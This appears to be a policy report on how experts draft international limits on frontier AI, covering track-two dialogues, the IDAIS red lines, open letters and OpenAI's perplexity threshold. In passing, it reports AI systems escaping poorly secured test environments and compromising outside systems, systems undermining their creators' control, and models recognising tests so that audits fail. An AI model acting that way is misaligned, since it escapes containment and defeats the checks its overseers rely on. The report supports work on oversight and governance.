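# Expert-drafted proposals for international limits on frontier AI: how they are written, adopted and stalled

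## What informal proposals are and what official adoption means

Scientists, research institutes, AI companies and campaign groups have drafted a growing number of proposals for international limits on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. These range from one-page calls for governments to forbid a particular behaviour to complete draft treaties with articles on inspection and withdrawal. The drafters work outside official negotiations, much as physicists and retired officials did on nuclear weapons during the Cold War, and their proposals bind no one until governments adopt them.

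### What the drafts would limit

These proposals usually target the training of very large models. A current AI model is an enormous set of numbers, called parameters, and training is the process that determines them. Computers run many examples through the model, measure how far each output is from the desired one, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the difference. The first long stage, pre-training, gives the model its basic abilities. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), it is also the most expensive and time-consuming stage in building a language model. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a question, and it does not change the parameters.

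Both activities consist of arithmetic, and the unit of account is the FLOP (floating-point operation), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Drafters measure the size of a training run by its total FLOP. The similar-looking FLOP/s, or FLOPS, is the speed of a machine, and the two are easy to confuse in a draft. A common rule of thumb for the total is:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

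A token is a word or a piece of a word. Training takes roughly two operations per parameter to pass each token through the model, and about four more to work out the adjustments. A hypothetical model with a trillion (10^12) parameters, trained on ten trillion (10^13) tokens of text, would therefore need about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. An AI chip, a processor that performs many multiplications at once, might sustain 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second on this work, so 20,000 chips would take about 87 days. Inference needs only the two operations per parameter for each token, so a 1,000-token answer from the same model would take about 2 × 10^15 FLOP, or about five seconds on one chip.

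That difference in scale is the main reason drafters choose to limit training. A run of this size ties up thousands of costly chips, and the electricity to run them, for months. Few companies can pay for it, and outsiders have some chance of noticing. A limit on training also takes effect before the dangerous ability exists. After training, the parameters are a file that a customer or thief can copy and run on far less hardware, so a limit would have to cover every copy. Finally, a FLOP total gives negotiators a single figure. It is only a loose measure of danger, though, since better methods produce more capable models with the same total, and developers can also increase ability by using more computing power for inference.

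Limits can apply to inference, the use of a trained model, as well as to training. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced a limit of each kind on itself on 30 November 2026, as Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reported. The company delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. It also promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model in research on more capable successors.

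### Official and unofficial tracks

Official talks between governments are called track one. In 1981 Joseph Montville, an American foreign service officer, coined the term "track two" for the unofficial conversations going on alongside them, which he wanted his colleagues to take more notice of. He defined it as "unofficial, informal interaction between members of adversarial groups or nations", meant to help resolve their conflict. Peter Jones, who negotiated arms-control treaties for the Canadian government and now runs and studies track two talks at the University of Ottawa, quotes this definition in *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice*. He doubts that any definition can cover every case, because some participants have no connection with the state and others are very close to it. This report uses the term more narrowly, for unofficial talks between experts from rival countries,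 who speak for themselves and bind nobody.

In track 1.5 meetings, officials attend in a private capacity alongside experts. Fraser (2012), in *Track Two Diplomacy*, also applies the label to people who hold no office but attend under something close to government instructions. Jones, in an interview for To Save the World's *Episode 534 Track Two Diplomacy*, uses it even for secret back-channel talks. So "track 1.5" on a document may refer to a seminar with a few civil servants or to something much nearer a negotiation, and only the list of participants will show which.

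According to Jones, a typical track-two series brings together six to eight people from each side for three- or four-day meetings over a year or two, with a neutral facilitator. Participants often spend the early sessions expressing anger. Later, the facilitator tries to get them to treat the dispute as a shared problem. Fraser distinguishes "hard" track two, which is meant to help governments reach an agreement, from "soft" track two, which is meant to improve each side's understanding of the other. Drafting a limit on AI belongs to the hard kind. The best-known success of that kind is probably the Oslo agreement between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization. Jones says that years of track-two meetings turned into track 1.5 talks under Norwegian auspices, which led to official diplomacy.

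Many AI proposals never go through a process like this. Some are track-two texts, which experts from rival states have agreed between them, and others are drafts by a single organisation. Readers easily confuse the two. The 2024 statement from Beijing by the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, is a track-two text. Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, a brief on US-Chinese dialogues, mention that it also had some corporate signatories. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, set out what a single organisation, the Future of Life Institute, wants every country to enforce. His list for the campaigning think tank, which he heads, includes licensing of AI companies and a halt to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. OpenAI's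 leaders proposed on 30 November that society should limit how far superintelligent systems may exceed human abilities.

Wording agreed at a joint meeting is some evidence of what informed people on the other side could accept, and the strength of that evidence depends on how close they are to their governments. A single organisation's draft provides no such evidence, however good it is. It can be more exact, though, because the organisation doesn't have to give up a number or a definition to keep a foreign colleague in the talks.

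### Why governments put up with unofficial drafting

Officials have long disliked private citizens who meddle in foreign policy. In 1799 the US Congress passed the Logan Act after Dr Logan went to Paris on his own initiative to discuss relations with the French government. The Act makes it a crime for a citizen to deal with a foreign government without authority in order to influence it in a dispute with the United States. The penalty is a fine or up to three years in prison, but prosecutors have hardly ever used the Act. Jones writes that many of Montville's colleagues still considered unofficial dialogue irrelevant or a nuisance, and that a study almost twenty years later found little change.

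Governments still use such dialogue, partly because they can deny involvement. Leaders who have sworn never to talk to an adversary can let a university or a private body host the meeting. If word gets out, Jones explains, they can present it as an academic conversation. The same distance lets a government disown talks it dislikes. George Shultz, in *Foreword for Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice*, recalls that as US Secretary of State he more than once had his staff tell a foreign government that Washington had nothing to do with a track-two initiative. After leaving office, he came to value the practice as a way to explore options "without committing anyone to anything".

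Unofficial experts can also do technical groundwork that officials lack the time or freedom to do. In the University of Ottawa's *Unofficial diplomacy*, Jones describes how, as a negotiator, he saw officials struggle to hold a real discussion while following rigid instructions. On AI, Guest and Williams think that track-two groups could usefully work on red lines (behaviours or uses that an agreement would forbid outright) and on the design of international institutions. They worry that participants might pass on knowledge that helps a rival build more dangerous systems, or might reveal how capable their own country's systems are, either to build trust or because the subject is hard to discuss otherwise. They consider red lines and institutions among the safer topics. Trying to set an exact technical threshold is presumably riskier, since a sensible figure depends on what each side can already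 build.

Informal talks also let a government try an idea on a rival before proposing it officially, when a hostile reaction would do it little harm. The Dartmouth Conferences, a series of meetings between American and Soviet citizens, began in 1960. Fraser, drawing on the conflict scholar Ronald Fisher, credits them with carrying important signals between the two countries and raising subjects that were not yet on the official agenda.

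All these uses depend on the participants' lack of authority, which is also the standing weakness of what they produce. Jones insists that people in track two are not diplomats and that their talks cannot replace official ones. Someone has to take the results into government, a step specialists call transfer, and Jones considers it a major hurdle. His partial remedy is to involve officials early, through track 1.5, which makes the results more credible and easier to pass on. Fraser, however, reports that a group that gets too close to government may lose the independence that made it useful. Anyone drafting an AI limit therefore has to decide before the first meeting how closely to involve officials.

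### Five stages of official uptake

Influence of this sort is hard to prove. Jones calls evaluating track two particularly difficult for the field, and much of the recorded credit comes from the groups themselves or their admirers. Governments' public actions are safer evidence. The scale below was devised for this report and has no standing in diplomacy.

| Stage | What has happened | What to look for |
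|---|---|---|
| Heard | Officials have received the proposal or listened to its authors | A briefing, or a participant who also advises a government |
| Cited | An official has referred to it in public | A speech, a government paper, a UN document |
| Talks opened | Governments have agreed to discuss it officially | A mandate that names a forum and a date |
| Text adopted | Governments have agreed on wording | A vote, a signature or a declared consensus |
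| In force | The text binds the states that have joined | The ratifications or the date that the text itself requires |

The Dartmouth meetings reached at least the first stage. Some of the Russian delegates also advised Mikhail Gorbachev, and Fraser reports that their policy papers have been partly credited for Gorbachev's new thinking on relations with the United States. A draft convention banning nuclear weapons reached the second stage. Lawyers, scientists and doctors outside government had written it, and Costa Rica and Malaysia had asked Ban Ki-moon, then UN Secretary-General, to circulate it. In a speech in October 2008, he called it a good starting point for negotiations, but the speech placed no new obligations on any government.

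Talks can go on for many years once they open. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reported that a UN conference in Geneva agreed in November 2026 to "elaborate" on a possible accord on autonomous weapons by 2028. Seven countries had proposed starting negotiations on actual rules, but their proposal failed. Max Tegmark, the founder of the Future of Life Institute, complained that states had settled for talking about the issue for a fourteenth year. A mandate to discuss is much weaker than a mandate to negotiate, but press reports often call both "talks".

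The Stockholm agreement of 1986 is an example of official adoption. NATO and Warsaw Pact states agreed to notify each other of troop movements and to accept inspections. Two years earlier, the EastWest Institute, a private body in New York, had hosted talks between officers of the two alliances. The institute claims that these talks helped to prepare the agreement, and Fraser repeats the claim. Stockholm also shows that governments may adopt a text without giving up any weapons. Much of what they agree to consists of confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that reduce misunderstanding without limiting what each state can build. War on the Rocks (2026) cites the example of the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963.

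A treaty can enter into force without binding the most important states. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has been in force since January 2021 and has 75 parties. All nine countries known or believed to have nuclear weapons stayed away from its first review conference, according to Head Topics' *UN nuclear ban conference urges human control of weapons*. For an AI limit, it would similarly matter whether the states that host the largest training runs had joined.

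### The position in December 2026

As of December 2026 there are many drafts, but no government is known to have accepted an international limit on frontier training. The closest is the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models of 21 September, in which 22 leaders asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. The Call is not binding and specifies no thresholds, and the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the listed signatories, Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reported. It also does not openly suggest a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. That puts the idea of a capability threshold, though no particular draft, at about the second stage.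 On 23 November UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states at a summit in Barbados to begin discussing a framework for AI risks. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* described this as a political appeal with no sign of commitments from Washington or Beijing. French President Emmanuel Macron told the same summit that 18 heads of state and government had signed a Paris Call for AI Security, and he wants companies to accept its principles as a condition of market access, dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reported. The US-Chinese dialogue on superintelligence agreed in September restrains neither country, and President Trump has since said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

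## Choosing who drafts and who convenes

Four kinds of group have drafted limits on AI: standing dialogues among scientists, standing dialogues among security specialists, large groups of people who signed an open letter, and single organisations working with their own staff. Anyone starting a proposal has to choose among these or combine them, and four tests can help them decide.

A group with access to officials can put a text in front of the people in government who would have to negotiate it. Technical authority is a group's standing to say what AI systems can do and whether a limit would work. Balance between countries is the extent to which experts from rival states help write the text. A group also needs the freedom to be specific, so that it can include a number, a definition or a deadline without losing members.

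These qualities tend to conflict. A member who advises a ministry brings access but may refuse wording that the ministry hasn't approved. Having members from more countries makes a text more credible, but it also gives more people a reason to ask for weaker wording.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The best-known scientists' group is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, or IDAIS. Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, convened the first meeting in October 2023 with Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu. According to IDAIS, the Safe AI Forum supports the series and takes no money from corporate AI laboratories. Participants talk for a day or more and agree on a statement. Since the second meeting,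 they have also presented it in person to officials or policymakers.

| Meeting | Listed signatories | Of whom Chinese | Main request | Contact with government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | 20 | 4 | Coordinated global action on safety research and governance | Published just before Britain's AI Safety Summit |
| Beijing, March 2024 | 25 | 13 | Five red lines and a plan to enforce them | Senior Chinese officials |
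| Venice, September 2024 | 33 | 12 | Emergency preparedness, proof of safety, verification research | A group of policymakers |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | List incomplete | Unknown | Verifiable red lines, safety checks on developers, safer designs | Senior Chinese officials |

The figures come from counting the signatory labels on IDAIS's website, sorted by employer. They include Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister whose entry gives no employer, as Chinese. She is the only person IDAIS labels as a Shanghai signatory, although Geoffrey Hinton, Yao and Russell all attended.

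At Oxford the signatories wanted governments and researchers to act together, so that uncontrolled frontier development would not pose unacceptable risks. Five months later, in Beijing, the group listed particular things that no AI system should do or be able to do. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains five red lines:

- Autonomous replication or improvement: no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. This includes creating new systems of similar or greater ability.
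- Power seeking: no system should act to increase its power and influence unduly.
- Weapons: no system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
- Cyberattacks: no system should be able to carry out attacks on its own that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm.
- Deception: no system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it might cross the other four lines.

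The signatories said this list was not exhaustive and attached a plan for enforcing it. They said governments should immediately start registering models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability, and that a country's access to world markets should depend on an international audit of its rules. Developers would have to show that their systems stay within the lines, through experiments, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. The signatories also called on AI developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

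That third is the only figure in the statement. The registration thresholds have no numbers, and someone else must decide where to draw the lines that depend on "unduly", "substantially" and "consistently". The signatories knew this, since they called for methods to make the lines testable before any system had a real chance of crossing them.

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from the Venice meeting, calls for each state to create an authority that can detect and respond to AI incidents, and for an international body to bring these authorities together. Developers would have to submit a safety case before deploying any model above an "early-warning threshold", a level of capability which suggests that a red line may be close. A safety case is a quantitative analysis that would convince scientists that a system's design is safe. States could also require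 independent experts to approve it before the developer continued training.

The Venice statement was more exact than the Beijing statement on procedure, but its prohibitions were softer. It cited the Beijing red lines only as an example of what developers should avoid, and its signatories wrote that scientists still needed to build more consensus on them. It presented conditional market access, which the Beijing statement had recommended outright, as one possible incentive. It also replaced the target of a third of research budgets with research funds worth "a significant fraction" of world spending on AI research and development.

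New members may explain part of this. The Venice list includes an executive of Singapore's communications regulator, a former president of Ireland and a researcher from Anthropic. But scientists who had already named the dangers would probably have moved on to mechanisms for handling them regardless of who joined.

The Shanghai meeting focused on deception. Participants discussed evidence that existing systems can, and sometimes do, undermine their creators' efforts to control them. They returned to red lines, now calling for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" for actions that AI must never take, with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. Three of the five Beijing red lines had concerned a system's capabilities, so the emphasis had moved towards verifiable conduct. As of July 2026, IDAIS's website listed no later meeting.

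Few groups could match IDAIS for technical authority, and its membership has been reasonably balanced since 2024. Its access to decision-makers is harder to judge. IDAIS reports that Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the Beijing statement, but this is the convenors' own account of a private meeting. On that evidence, the red lines rank as "heard" on the five-stage scale. The group's summaries of its four meetings mention no similar session with senior American officials. The company signatories in Beijing included the chief executives of Zhipu AI and RealAI and the head of research at ByteDance, but nobody from a leading American developer. Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed in Venice, though the list does not indicate that Anthropic endorsed the text.

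### The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

Security specialists have been meeting for longer. The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have run a track-two dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. They had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from the Tsinghua side. Brookings (2025) stresses that the dialogue has kept consistent teams, which is unusual when administrations in Washington change.

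The participants found early on that they lacked shared definitions, so the American and Chinese experts each wrote a glossary. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* explains that each team wanted to know precisely what the other meant by a word. A joint glossary would have needed a compromise on every entry, and a compromise can hide the disagreement that a negotiator most needs to see. Writing parallel glossaries is probably the most useful technique the dialogue has produced for anyone drafting a limit in English and Chinese.

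The dialogue also reached a substantive agreement that humans should stay in control of decisions to launch nuclear weapons, a principle that Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed in November 2024. Brookings is openly proud of this. The sequence shows that a track-two group had settled on a principle both leaders were willing to accept. It does not prove that the experts persuaded the leaders, since both governments had their own reasons to agree to something so modest.

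In September 2026 two participants, one American and one Chinese, published further proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. The American, Melanie Sisson of Brookings, wants only humans to have the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command, control and communications systems or its strategically important infrastructure. She argues that an autonomous system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control. The country under attack might then be unable to tell whether the attack was accidental or ordered, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.

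Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed explicit red lines against AI deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons and against autonomous attacks on nuclear command systems. He would also protect energy, finance and healthcare. He further proposed a shared definition of "meaningful human control" and a military hotline for AI incidents. He imagines a case in which one country's defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates before anyone has understood what happened. The first government could use the hotline to explain that the operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

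All of these measures concern the military use of AI. None would set up inspections of data centres or restrict the training of frontier models. Two people from the dialogue wrote them under their own names, so they are not a text that both delegations have agreed on. The Straits Times reported that neither government had publicly endorsed them.

Jiang wants a definition because without one both countries could use the same language to justify different levels of machine autonomy. In *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, Jiang suggests starting with more research on how armed forces actually use AI. After seven years of meetings and several volumes on terminology, Jiang, who took part in the dialogue, still considers its central phrase undefined. The talks may still have shown the experts how much two governments could disagree about while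 using the same words.

A more practical objection to the hotline is that Chinese officials may not answer it in time. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University points to the existing crisis line between the two militaries, which Chinese officials declined to answer when the United States called about a suspected spy balloon in February 2023. She expects Chinese officers to wait until the top leadership has settled on a response, "which may take days if not longer". Sisson and Jiang are worried about decisions that governments might have to make in minutes. A new line would help only if Beijing also allowed whoever answers it to speak, and neither proposal, as reported, addresses that.

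Even so, the dialogue has probably had the best access of any group described here. It may have gained that access more easily in Beijing than in Washington. China's Foreign Ministry assigns AI to its arms-control department, which also handles nuclear weapons and missiles. In Washington, the National Security Council, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies share responsibility for AI. A Chinese convenor therefore has an obvious office to approach, while an American one may have to persuade several agencies that disagree.

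Some of the Chinese participants prefer to move slowly. In the collection by Xiao and colleagues, Sun Chenghao, a fellow at the Tsinghua centre, calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. He advises both governments to build on the principle they have already accepted before they attempt substantive military talks or technical cooperation. For instance, they could extend human control to other strategic weapons and let track-two groups start working out which ones. Xiao, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, favours starting with a hierarchy of risks, an idea she takes from Sisson. She thinks academic and technical discussion of such a hierarchy would reduce misunderstanding. Security experts are well suited to this work, but it would not limit how companies train models.

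### Open letters from staff and scientists

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools" that would make it possible to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development. They wrote that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results. No company or country wants to slow down alone. The signatories wanted the means to slow down in case governments or companies later need to buy time, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

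This differs from the Beijing red line on self-improvement, which allows a system to improve itself if a human has approved and assisted. A company that had AI agents design its next model, with a manager approving each stage, would probably comply with the Beijing wording, but it would still be doing what worried the employees.

The signatories have unusual technical authority because they work on the systems in question. They include Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. The statement is poorly balanced between countries. The first twenty people listed on the website are all at American companies or at foundations tied to them, seven of them at Anthropic, and the statement addresses its request to one government. A Chinese official could easily take the statement for an American plan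 to manage a race that American companies are winning.

It is also hard to tell from the number of signatories how much they agree. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, commented that the world must coordinate to slow down the race. John Schulman of Thinking Machines signed to help establish common knowledge that coordination may become necessary, and he wants companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily. Christian Ryan of Anthropic linked a US-backed effort to the liberties of the free world. All three could sign because the request contains no threshold, forum or date. The list of signatories doesn't show how many colleagues refused or why, so the statement is good evidence of concern inside the companies but weak evidence of majority opinion there.

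The Center for American Progress picked up the phrase in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which urged Washington and Beijing to discuss the idea in their official dialogue. It suggested that they begin by finding a way to define urgent safety concerns and by sharing AI research. The think tank had put the employees' request in a form that officials could place on an agenda, which the employees had not tried to do.

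On 13 October 2026, around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio, made a narrower request for an international body to oversee advanced AI systems capable of cyberattacks. The body would set industry-wide containment standards and keep a registry of significant security incidents, which the scientists thought should eventually be public. They said developers should at first keep such models cut off from external networks and under independent oversight. They wanted organisations that build or test these models to adopt strict containment immediately, while governments worked on something more formal.

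Timing helped the letter. In the preceding months, several AI models had got out of poorly secured test environments and compromised outside systems. A month before the letter, six American companies had signed a voluntary White House accord on safety measures that had no formal means of enforcement. The scientists argued that such commitments were not enough.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter. He has argued that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures and do not point to an existential risk. His view weakens the case for this letter less than it would weaken the case for a general ban, because containment standards are a fairly ordinary response to engineering failures. Four days before the letter was published, Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, said the EU's AI Act was sufficient to deal with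 rogue AI. Her remark may matter more to the letter's prospects than LeCun's view, because an official who believes existing law covers the problem has little reason to negotiate a new body.

### Leaks, missing participants and vague wording

Informal dialogues can do harm even when they produce nothing. The most carefully studied danger is that participants leak knowledge. Guest and Williams give an example of how hard it can be to separate safety from capability. Developers often train models on human ratings of their answers, which makes the models easier to steer and therefore safer, but also more useful to whoever owns them, including a rival's armed forces. Research on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, also seems to have helped developers build systems that can handle longer texts.

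Leaks about a country's AI capabilities could also do damage. A rival who learned of a weakness, say in the AI that runs a power grid, would know where to attack, and one who became more certain about what the other side could do might act more boldly. It is unclear whether such leaks would also speed up the race between developers. Guest and Williams compare two formal models. More disclosure makes the race more dangerous in one model, but in the other it does so only where a small lead greatly increases the chance of being first. They conclude that national security is the stronger reason for caution.

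Their safeguard is to choose the agenda carefully. Participants can compare how their companies assess risks before releasing a model, or how outside auditors and attack teams test it. They can also discuss how a government should organise safety evaluations, and the implications of recently published research. Some technical subjects are fairly safe too, such as how several AI systems behave when they interact, or how to detect that a system is acting abnormally. Discussing what each side is investing in is riskier, because people can hardly do it without revealing what they have. Guest and Williams consider only what happens in the discussion itself, not the possibility that attending makes someone an easier target for spies.

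A numerical limit is awkward to discuss because the experts best able to set it are company staff with unpublished results. A convenor could ask the delegations to work out their figures separately, using published data, and then compare their methods at the meeting.

Unrepresentative membership is harder to deal with. People who join a dialogue on catastrophic AI risk usually believe in it already, so their agreement may be little evidence of what colleagues who stayed away think. Jiang adds that both official and track-two talks should include views from the Global South, partly because competition between the major powers affects the security of developing countries. Sun insists that US-Chinese cooperation is not meant to create a "G2" in which two countries decide for everyone, but countries outside the room may well see it that way. Guest and Williams note that some American policymakers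 resent having to make concessions to China just to get a dialogue.

A convenor can reduce the problem by publishing each participant's employer and country, as IDAIS has largely done, and by inviting at least one serious sceptic. LeCun, for example, might never sign a statement on existential risk, but he could say whether a particular containment rule made technical sense. His support for one clause would carry more weight than another signature from someone already convinced.

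The easiest way to get 25 people from rival countries to sign a statement is to remove whatever they disagree about, but this can leave the text so vague that readers may think it settles more than it does. The Brookings-Tsinghua glossaries are one safeguard. Drafters could also apply their text to a few invented cases before publishing it. Suppose an AI agent rewrites the training program for its successor and an engineer approves the change without reading it. If two signatories of the Beijing statement disagreed about whether this crossed the line, they would know which words still needed work.

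### Matching the group to the aim

| Group | Access to officials | Technical authority | Balance between countries | Freedom to be specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists' dialogue (IDAIS) | Direct in China, less visible in the United States | High | Good since 2024 | Moderate: named dangers, no thresholds |
| Security dialogue (Brookings-Tsinghua) | Probably the best | Strong on military use, less so on training | Two national teams | Greater when members write under their own names |
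| Company staff (*Pacing the Frontier*) | Through senior signatories and the press | Highest on current systems | Poor | Low |
| Scientists' open letter (October 2026) | Uncertain | High | 34 countries | Good on a narrow subject |
| Single organisation | Depends on its contacts | Depends on its staff | None | Highest |

A bilateral security dialogue is the natural forum for a proposal to restrict military uses of AI. Its members know the people who would have to carry out the rule, and they can find out privately whether a phrase will cause trouble. A list of dangerous AI abilities needs scientists, preferably from both countries, because officials will want to know that the dangers are real and that their rival's experts recognise them too.

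Open letters are better for getting a subject noticed. They work quickly and can give officials a ready-made request after an incident. They are a poor way to write detailed rules, since hundreds of people can't negotiate a definition. The October letter was fairly specific because it covered only one class of systems, and organisers of later letters could do the same.

A cap on training needs exact numbers and definitions, and a single organisation is the most likely to supply them. Once it has a draft, it should take it to a dialogue that includes experts from the rival country and ask them to criticise it, without expecting them to sign. Their objections would show which clauses are unfamiliar and which their government could never accept. The organisation would keep control of the text, and the foreign experts could speak freely because their names would not be on it.

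## Choosing what to limit: behaviour, capability, computing power or chips

Suppose the drafters of an agreement fear that AI systems will soon build their own successors with little human involvement. A limit on behaviour would forbid any system from improving itself without a person's approval. A limit on capability would forbid companies from training or using a model that scores above a set level in tests of AI research. A limit on computing power would ban training runs above a stated number of FLOP, and a limit on chips would stop factories from making processors that can train such models.

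| Object | What the limit forbids | When a breach becomes visible | Who can measure it | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | An act, such as a system copying itself without approval | When the system does it, in a test or in the world | Mainly the developer, from its records | Training of any size, and abilities the system never uses |
| Capability | Training or using a model above a level of ability | Usually after a stage of training, when testers examine the model | The developer, or outside testers with access to the model | Any amount of computing power, if the model stays below the level |
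| Computing power | A training run above a set number of FLOP | During the run, or earlier if someone notices the chips being assembled | The developer and the owner of the data centre; outsiders can estimate | Smaller runs, better methods and inference |
| Chips | Making, selling or keeping processors that can train frontier models | When a factory makes or ships them | Chipmakers, their suppliers, and customs and tax officials | Running existing models |

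A breach is generally visible earlier, and to more outsiders, when the limit is on physical things such as chips. But these limits also stop more harmless work, since the same chips can train a dangerous model or one that designs medicines.

### Behaviour

Some of the Beijing red lines, such as the one against power seeking, limit behaviour. Officials can understand such a rule without statistics, and companies can accept it easily because it doesn't restrict what they build. But outside a test, the first sign of a breach may be the harm the rule was meant to prevent.

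Developers try to catch bad behaviour before release, but this is getting harder. In his essay *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published by OpenAI on 22 November 2026, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects models to become more aware of when they are being tested and the main auditing methods to work less well. In Anthropic's automated tests for misaligned behaviour (behaviour that departs from what people intended), larger models got lower (better) scores, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 down to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, cautioned that the models' growing awareness of tests complicates this result, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. The larger models may behave better, or they may be better at recognising a test. A behavioural limit therefore needs monitoring in ordinary use and a duty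 to report incidents, as well as tests before release.

### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold applies to what a model could do, even if it has never done it. Governments can therefore act earlier, but someone has to measure the ability. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed proposals published since 2023 and found that researchers generally consider capability testing an immature science. Rewording a question can change a model's score considerably, and nobody can list every dangerous ability in advance. Britain's AI Security Institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe.

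Test results are also hard to turn into a decision. A model that can't answer questions about biology is unlikely to help anyone make a biological weapon, but one that can answer them isn't necessarily dangerous. Scholefield and colleagues take this point from the researcher Righetti, who suggests working backwards from evidence that would convince policymakers, such as a hypothetical randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a weapon with a model's help. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who have drafted several international proposals, think developers should have to produce positive evidence that a model is safe. Who has the burden of proof can matter more than the threshold itself, because many test results will be ambiguous. An ambiguous result lets training continue if the regulator has to prove danger, but stops it if the developer has to prove safety.

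A more basic objection is that nobody has a true scale of AI ability. Gregory Lewis's August 2026 forum post, *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, compares two popular charts of AI progress. One rises in roughly a straight line and the other exponentially, but he argues that they are essentially the same picture with a different vertical axis. He wants a scale on which equal steps mean equal gains, as they do in degrees or seconds. Without one, a rule could not let capability rise by a fixed amount each year, because there would be no agreed unit. A simple threshold could still be used, because it only requires testers to say whether one model is more capable than another.

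### OpenAI's proposal: a threshold based on perplexity

Pachocki proposed a single measure, called perplexity, as a basis for common limits. Pre-training teaches a model to predict the next token in a text. To check how well it has learned, researchers take a text that the model hasn't seen and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. With N tokens and probabilities p₁ to p_N:

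log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

If a model gives the correct tokens in a four-token text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1, its log-perplexity is 1.15 and its perplexity is about 3.2. On average, it was about as uncertain as someone choosing among three equally likely tokens. A better model might give the same tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.3, for a lower log-perplexity of 0.68 and a perplexity of about 2. Developers also call log-perplexity the pre-training loss.

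Pachocki published OpenAI's values, which the company had treated as commercially sensitive. The perplexities below are calculated on the assumption that he used natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Model | What Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 2.5 | GPT-4 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
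| About 0.76 | 2.1 | A later model he does not name | Groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Future models | Further "transformative capabilities", of an unknown kind |

Small differences in perplexity have accompanied very large differences in ability. Pachocki thinks the measure will stay informative after today's tests are out of date, just as the tests used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 were out of date by the time of GPT-4. It would also work regardless of how much of the research AI systems were doing themselves. He wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The milestone for that might be a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or programs read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers.

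OpenAI adopted the idea eight days later in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, which sets out two principles. The first is that society should place evolving limits on how intelligent superintelligence becomes relative to people, even if developers learn to align it perfectly, because something far beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control. The second is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold. OpenAI thinks the test for passing the first threshold should be whether people can still monitor the model, but it doesn't give a value for that threshold or say who would enforce it.

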